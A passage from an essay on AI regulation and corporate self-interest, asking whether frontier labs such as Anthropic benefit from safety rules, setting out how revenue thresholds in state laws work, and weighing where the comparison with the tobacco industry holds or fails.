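The former diplomat James Andrew Lewis told the New York Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors" (Earle, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, 2026). Sacks made a similar accusation in July 2026, saying that treating Chinese open models as stolen property would discourage the American companies that build on them, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). Anthropic would gain from rules that held back free rivals to its models, whatever its reasons for wanting them.

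The state laws passed so far do not crush small companies with paperwork, despite warnings from Sacks and others. Illinois's audit law applies to developers of frontier models, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The heaviest duties in California's SB 53 start at $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up with ten employees is exempt.

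A company just above the threshold is in a worse position. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. Such a law could protect the leaders from their nearest challengers even though it spares start-ups. Investigators should ask which companies are about to cross the threshold, and whether the leaders asked for that threshold.

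Weakening a rule can also favour large companies, so whether someone wants more regulation or less does not show whose interests they serve. Tech Policy Press argues that proposed changes to European data law would leave small firms struggling to document "appropriate" safeguards while giving dominant firms permission to process sensitive data at scale.

Karpf applies the same reasoning to a slowdown. He points out that when Amodei proposed one, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares on the claim of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown would probably suit the leader better than the companies trying to catch up. But OpenAI, which Karpf describes as losing to Anthropic, also welcomed the proposal, and in July employees of several leading companies had called for a slowdown.

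A company can also lose business by taking safety positions. In 2026 the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, in a dispute over limits on military use of its models. A federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction on March 26, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. If Anthropic had wanted only a reputation for caution, it could have given way once the government became hostile. The stand may have attracted other customers, but Anthropic could not have counted on that.

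People who accuse safety groups of self-interest have interests too. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who has steered policy to the industry's benefit. The project itself campaigns against corporate influence, so it is not neutral. Opponents of regulation may also organise campaigns that look spontaneous. Johnston's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026) reports suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced chips from China. The similarity suggests coordination but doesn't show that anyone paid for it. Investigators who trace the funding of pro-regulation groups should trace their opponents' funding in the same way.

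### Where the tobacco comparison fails

Tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product was dangerous, whereas AI developers warn the public about theirs. Kayser-Bril adds that even the nuclear industry, which has real catastrophes to fear, has always played them down. Hiscott accepts that the warnings limit the comparison, but offers the cynical explanation that companies stressing how hard the danger is to manage may persuade regulators that only they can manage it.

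The tobacco company Philip Morris did eventually acknowledge, in 1999, an overwhelming medical consensus that smoking causes cancer, and it later supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising and new products would help preserve the market leader's position. The law still gave the public protections it had lacked. But Philip Morris spoke 35 years after the Surgeon General's report, while AI executives gave their warnings before the disaster they described.

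The tobacco archives were damaging because they showed executives denying in public what their own scientists told them in private. Nothing similar has emerged about AI and catastrophe. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei largely agreed in public about the danger, and Anthropic went on building more capable models. This weakens any claim that the companies are hiding what they believe about extreme risk. An investigator can instead look for gaps between what the companies say and what they do, starting with public records.

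The other major difference is that part of the harm lies in the future. By 1953, researchers could count smokers who had died of lung cancer. Nobody can count the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened, so a request for more evidence may be entirely honest, though it can also be a mistake. Suppose a rule costs 1 unit and would prevent 200 units of harm. The rule is worth having if there is more than a 0.5 percent chance that it will be needed and will work. Requiring the harm to be more likely than not before acting means requiring a probability at least 100 times as high.

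The same calculation shows where influence could enter. If one forecaster puts the chance at 0.1 percent, the rule's expected benefit is 0.2 and it is not worth the cost. If another puts it at 5 percent, the expected benefit is 10. A company that wanted to change the answer could fund the forecasters whose assumptions suited it, without distorting any experiment. For future risks, investigators should therefore examine who pays for the forecasts, the imagined attack scenarios and the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous.

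*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* proposes rules that would produce evidence, such as duties to document and report risks, without restricting what companies may build. These rules offer a way to test whether people who ask for more proof are sincere, since anyone who thinks the evidence is too thin should support at least some of them. A company that cites the lack of evidence and then opposes a duty to collect it is behaving much as the tobacco companies did.

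The comparison applies to present harms with little adjustment. Kayser-Bril reports that in March 2026, when Meta and YouTube were in court accused of designing addictive products, their experts argued that the evidence against them was too weak. Both companies belong to corporate groups that build frontier AI models. Such a group can warn about future AI while casting doubt on present harm from its products, so an investigator should record a company's position on each harm separately.
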